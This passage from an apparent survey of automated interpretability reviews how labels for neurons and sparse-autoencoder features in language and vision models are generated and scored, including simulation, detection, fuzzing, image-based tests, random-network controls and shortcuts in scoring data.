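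Both old labels were clearly too broad, but the new ones may not have the right boundaries. The Dart sentence contains nearly everything in its description, so it can't show which part matters. The invented titles also don't show whether "hates" in an ordinary sentence would activate the feature. Changing one element at a time, as Cammarata and colleagues did with their drawn curves, would help answer both questions.

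The training score may even encourage narrow descriptions, because a single strongly activating text is enough for the maximum score. A description that covers a tenth of what activates a feature can score as well as one that covers everything. Labels made from MAEM text were narrow in this way, and only a test on natural passages revealed it. The comparisons in the table rely on text written from the descriptions or on the model's output, so they would not detect this narrowness.

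### Editing and generating images

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) had already built an agent that runs its own experiments on image models. The agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, to write short programs that call a set of tools. One tool retrieves the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most. Others generate a picture from a text prompt, edit an existing picture, or use a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe what a group of pictures has in common. The fresh copy hasn't seen the earlier experiments, so its description is less likely to be biased towards the agent's hypothesis.

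MAIA often started with the photographs that most activated a unit, then tested an idea based on them. For a unit that seemed to respond to bow ties, it generated one picture of a bow tie on a pet and another on a child. In another experiment, it added antelope horns to a horse. This edit separates the effect of the horns from that of the animal, using a combination that hardly any photograph shows.

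The researchers used MAIA to describe 100 units in each of three networks and compared its descriptions with those from MILAN, an older program that describes only the photographs that activate a unit most. For a quarter of the units, human experts also wrote descriptions, using the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each description into ideas for pictures that should or shouldn't activate the unit. It then pooled the ideas from all the methods and picked the ones that best and least matched each description. This is fairer than testing each description only on pictures made from it, because a narrow description is also tested on pictures based on the other methods' ideas.

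MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of synthetic images, because MAIA also used GPT-4V, a much more capable model than MILAN. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images.

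Later agents kept MAIA's design but used different models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet MAIA's tools and more freedom in how they write experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a similar agent to label SAE features in image models. The agent first sees the top photographs, then has up to 25 rounds to test hypotheses on generated and edited pictures.

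*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaced the agent with a simple loop. It starts with ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes a new concept and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept that covers the three highest-scoring ones.

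One unit's initial category was "pool table", but pictures of weightlifting activated it more. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a picture generated from LINE's label activated the labelled unit more than a control picture did 97% of the time. For three programs that rely mainly on real photographs, the figures were 85% to 88%.

As with SAEExplainer, this test closely resembles what the method optimizes. A second measure was whether pictures that matched a label better also activated the unit more. LINE did best on this for four of the six networks. For the two trained on photographs of places, Describe-and-Dissect did best. This program starts from captions of the parts of real photographs that activate the unit most strongly.

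## Testing labels on held-out text and on purpose-made cases

Researchers test a label on inputs that the labelling model did not see. They can take these inputs from a corpus or have a model write new ones to fit the label, as in most of the tests of SAGE and SAEExplainer. The two approaches tend to catch opposite mistakes.

### Three scores that use natural text

The oldest score is *simulation*, the correlation that OpenAI used for its neuron labels in 2023. If $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$ and $\hat a_i$ the language model's prediction from the label, the score over all tokens in all the test passages is

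$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The test passages are usually a mix of the feature's strongest examples and random text. Paulo and colleagues estimated that predicting the activations of 100,000 features one token at a time, with 100 passages each, would cost about $18,700. A faster version would cost about $3,600, but it needs probabilities that the companies behind the best closed models don't provide.

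Their own two scores cost only about 600 to 700 dollars each. The scoring model reads the label and five passages at a time. In *detection* it says which of them activate the feature, and in *fuzzing* whether the marked tokens in each one fit the label. Both tasks have yes-or-no answers, so the usual summary is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of other passages rejected}\big)$$

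Guessing gives 50%. In fuzzing, the "other passages" are those with marks on the wrong tokens.

The three scores can disagree sharply. One label in the study described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scoring model recognized the marked verbs, but only 0.43 on detection, because such verbs occur in all sorts of passages. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, which requires the model to predict which part of the address activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

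### A detection score worked by hand

Suppose a feature responds only to the American football position tight end. A researcher tests three labels on twelve passages. Four of the passages activate the feature, including one about the tight end Rob Gronkowski. Four are easy negatives, about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, rules for online advertising, a recipe and a train timetable. The last four are near misses, about a defensive end, a left tackle, a guard and a running back. Assume the scoring model applies every label literally.

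| Label | Activating passages accepted | Easy negatives rejected | Near misses rejected | Score with easy negatives | Score with near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American football positions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 100% | 50% |
| The tight end position | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Rob Gronkowski as a tight end | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The label that is too broad scores the same as the correct one when the negatives are easy, but falls to chance when they are near misses. With two easy negatives and two near misses, it would score 75%. The narrow label scores badly with either kind of negative because it doesn't cover all the activating passages.

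A random sample of text contains mostly easy negatives. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text. If a feature is active on exactly 0.1% of passages and its label covers those plus an equal number of others, the label wrongly accepts about one negative in 1,000 and has a balanced accuracy of 99.95%. A label that covers only half of the activating passages gets 75%. The $F_1$ score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted passages that activate the feature) and recall $R$ (the share of activating passages that the label accepts), treats the two errors alike:

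$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 67\%$$

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a test of the metrics themselves. They start with a correct concept and either add incorrect positives or remove correct ones. A useful metric's score should fall in both cases.

Paulo and colleagues suggest finding near misses among passages that activate features with similar directions. They cite earlier work in which many labels were not enough to tell such features apart. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a near miss. Their instructions to the scoring model include a sample label about football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The sample answers reject a passage about a defensive end but accept one about tackles and a guard.

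### Writing text from the label

The same three labels rank differently when they are tested on text written from them. A model asked for sentences about American football positions might write about a quarterback, a linebacker, a guard and a tight end. Only the last would activate the feature, so the broad label scores 25%. Four sentences about Gronkowski as a tight end would all activate it, so the narrow label, which did worst on natural text with easy negatives, gets a perfect score.

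*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's neuron labels on both natural text and sentences written for the test. The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also collected corpus text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the activating words fit the label. On average, 64% of the words that fit a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fit its label. The mean $F_1$ score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random neurons.

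The label "days of the week" for one neuron produced both false positives and false negatives. The neuron was active on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday", and it was active on a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high simulation score. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten passages, the five strongest examples and five random ones. The strongest examples all contain "2000", so only a random passage containing "2001" could reveal the mistake. If a share $q$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one such passage is

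$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

That is about half a percent for $q = 0.1\%$. When GPT-3.5 writes sentences from the label, about half of them contain "2001", which makes the mistake obvious.

The figures are low partly because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active. OpenAI's simulation score gives more weight to strong activations, and a label can predict those well while missing weak ones. The $F_1$ and simulation scores were almost unrelated (correlation −0.1), but all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that even a good measure might show little correlation.

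### Generating images from the label

For vision models, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use an image generator to make pictures from a label and compare the unit's activations on them, $A_1$, with its activations on a set of ordinary photographs, $A_0$:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The result is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same benchmark for LINE in 2026.

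Kopf and colleagues first tried the method on output units, whose correct labels are known. Across four networks, correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 and random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The generated pictures activated these units slightly more than real photographs of the same class, but the ranges overlapped heavily. These results are reassuring after the problems with optimized images, but they cover only units that each stand for a nameable object.

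They then scored three labelling programs on units from later layers of six networks. MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, close to guessing, and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.78 to 0.95. INVERT, which chooses the label that best separates a unit's strong activations from its weak ones, averaged 0.73 to 0.96, but it optimizes the same measure used for scoring. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the generator, since some of MILAN's labels, such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", are hard to draw.

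CoSy is lenient towards narrow labels. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures made from the label "Dalmatian" will beat nearly every random photograph. The label "animal" does worse. If a quarter of its pictures show dogs and the rest activate the unit no more than random photographs do, its score is about

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

### Both tests on the same features

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores every label using both natural text and text written for the test. *Clarity* compares the feature's activations on text written from the label with its activations on random corpus passages. For *responsiveness* and *purity*, GPT-4o mini rates how clearly the concept appears in natural passages drawn from different activation levels. Responsiveness measures whether passages with the concept activate the feature more, and purity falls when passages without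 the concept also activate it strongly.

One SAE feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the natural passages that activated the feature contained the word, but low on clarity because text written about belts did not use the idiom.

Labels based on MAEM text were instead too narrow, and a test using text written from those labels could easily have missed this.

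Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 features of each kind in Gemma 2, using their own labels and those from Neuronpedia:

| Features | Source of labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
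| SAE, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

SAE features beat neurons on natural text but lost to them on text written for the test, so which looks better depends on the kind of test used. Of the measures, clarity also fell most with the larger SAE. Puri and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary divides concepts so finely that the labelling model can't describe them precisely enough.

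They also looked at Llama 3.1 neuron labels that another group had optimized for simulation. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity.

### When the feature fails instead of the label

When text written to match a feature's label doesn't activate the feature, the label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some examples of its own concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these explanations by leaving out the label. GPT-4.1 mini reads 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automated label to the instructions made the new text less likely to activate the feature, which the researchers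 think happened because the labels were sometimes too general.

They tested 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (6%) responded to no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

To check that the generated text was a fair test, people compared passages with a feature's known examples without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real passages that had activated it. So the failures were mostly due to the features rather than to flaws in the generated text.

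Absorption is one known reason a feature can miss text that fits its label. A general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive because a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. Even a perfectly worded label for the mathematics feature would fail on test passages written about algebra. Someone using a feature for harmful requests as an alarm therefore couldn't tell from the passages that activate it most strongly which harmful requests it would miss.

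Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs, which is a second possible reason for the drop in clarity that Puri and colleagues measured. However, Tian and colleagues kept only features that were common enough and stayed active on shortened passages, which makes their comparison between sizes less certain. These criteria excluded 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in those with 65,000.

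### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applies the random-network control to these scores. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores for the random copies were close to those for the trained models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random code.

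A random network still gives the same word a similar internal state each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. The label "the word 'river'" would then be correct and score well. The researchers measured how many different tokens a feature responds to with entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and $\log 8$ for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise this way, so the features differed even though their labels scored about the same.

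The finding is narrower than the title might suggest, and the researchers do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They found a larger gap for the smallest models, and they mention earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A defender of the scores can reasonably reply that they measure whether a label fits a feature, so a correct label for a dull feature *should* score well. But many papers use these scores to argue that a new SAE has found meaningful structure, and the control undermines that argument.

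Paulo and colleagues ran a different control, a randomly initialized SAE on a trained model. Its labels scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE's labels. These scores can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, though they often fail to do the same for the underlying network.

### Answering without reading the label

A scoring model may also be able to answer correctly by using patterns in how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such shortcuts in public test data with simple rules that used neither the label nor the text.

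The clearest case was in fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, where the number of marked tokens could reveal the answer. In activating passages, the program marks every token that reaches at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. In the other passages, it marks random tokens. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. This average includes weakly active tokens, so the randomly marked passages get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one run, every randomly marked passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so counting the marks gave the correct answer for all 25 passages.

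Over 1,001 runs on 500 GPT-2 features, a rule given the number of marks in the wrong passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the labels. A second rule, which inferred the pattern from the marks in each run, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the original program.

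Simulation has a similar problem. Neuronpedia's stored examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the activation peaks on the ninth token, which is the middle one. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gave a correlation of 0.732 without any label.

A simulation score can also be high because the model knows which *passages* activate a feature, without knowing which tokens do. Chen separates the two parts:

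$$r = \eta\,\hat\eta\; r_{\text{between}} + r_{\text{within}}\,\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. $\eta$ is the score for predicting each passage's true average at every token, and $\hat\eta$ is the same quantity for the predictions. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

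Scoring models do not necessarily use a shortcut that is available to them. When Chen gave the right and wrong passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001. Another scoring model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepted activating passages 24 points less often when their middle token was unmarked. It may have been using position, or those passages may have been harder.

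On new text cut at random positions, simulation clearly depended on the labels. A commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 when given the correct labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. For an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019.

Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts change which features or SAEs rank highest. This is only weak reassurance about the ranking of features, because when Chen deliberately planted a position cue in real data, the same test missed it in all 200 trials. For future work, Chen recommends four checks:

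- Report the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the label.
- Cut passages at random positions, and keep the marker that opens a text when computing activations.
- Draw the marks for wrong passages from the same distribution as those for right ones.
- Report the part of a simulation score that comes from within passages.

None of these checks would reveal that "American football positions" is too broad. That still takes near misses or written text.

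### Comparing scores with people's judgments

The best evidence for the scores is that they agree with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels fit about 700 passages, on a scale from 1 to 4. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The agreement is substantial, but a person who sees the label "belt" next to a passage containing "under his belt" may also rate the label highly.

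Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to image SAEs and checked it in a user study. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model predicts the feature's activation on each patch from the captions and the label. Common measures of SAE quality, such as sparsity and reconstruction error, did not correlate with the simulation score or with one another. The test uses five images that activate the feature strongly and five random ones, so an overly broad label can pass for the same reason as in OpenAI's test.

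Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, do without generated labels and use attributes that people have already marked in images. For each attribute, such as a striped belly on a bird, their program looks for a small group of features that together are active on the right images:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the images with the attribute.
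2. Set aside the images on which it is active.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining ones.
4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's $F_1$ score.

A good match could still come from something that usually accompanies stripes. The researchers therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid belly and a striped one. If the features represent stripes, at least one in the group should be active for the image with stripes, and none should be active for the image without them.

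Only two of the evaluated measures, the matching score and the score for these edits, reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less well to the edits, and medium-sized ones gave the best balance. A researcher who relied only on the matching score would have chosen an SAE that was too large.

The edited pairs serve the same purpose as near misses because they change only the tested property. In text, an equivalent edit would replace "tight end" with "defensive end" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The method covers only annotated attributes, so it misses a feature's reliable response to anything nobody thought to annotate.
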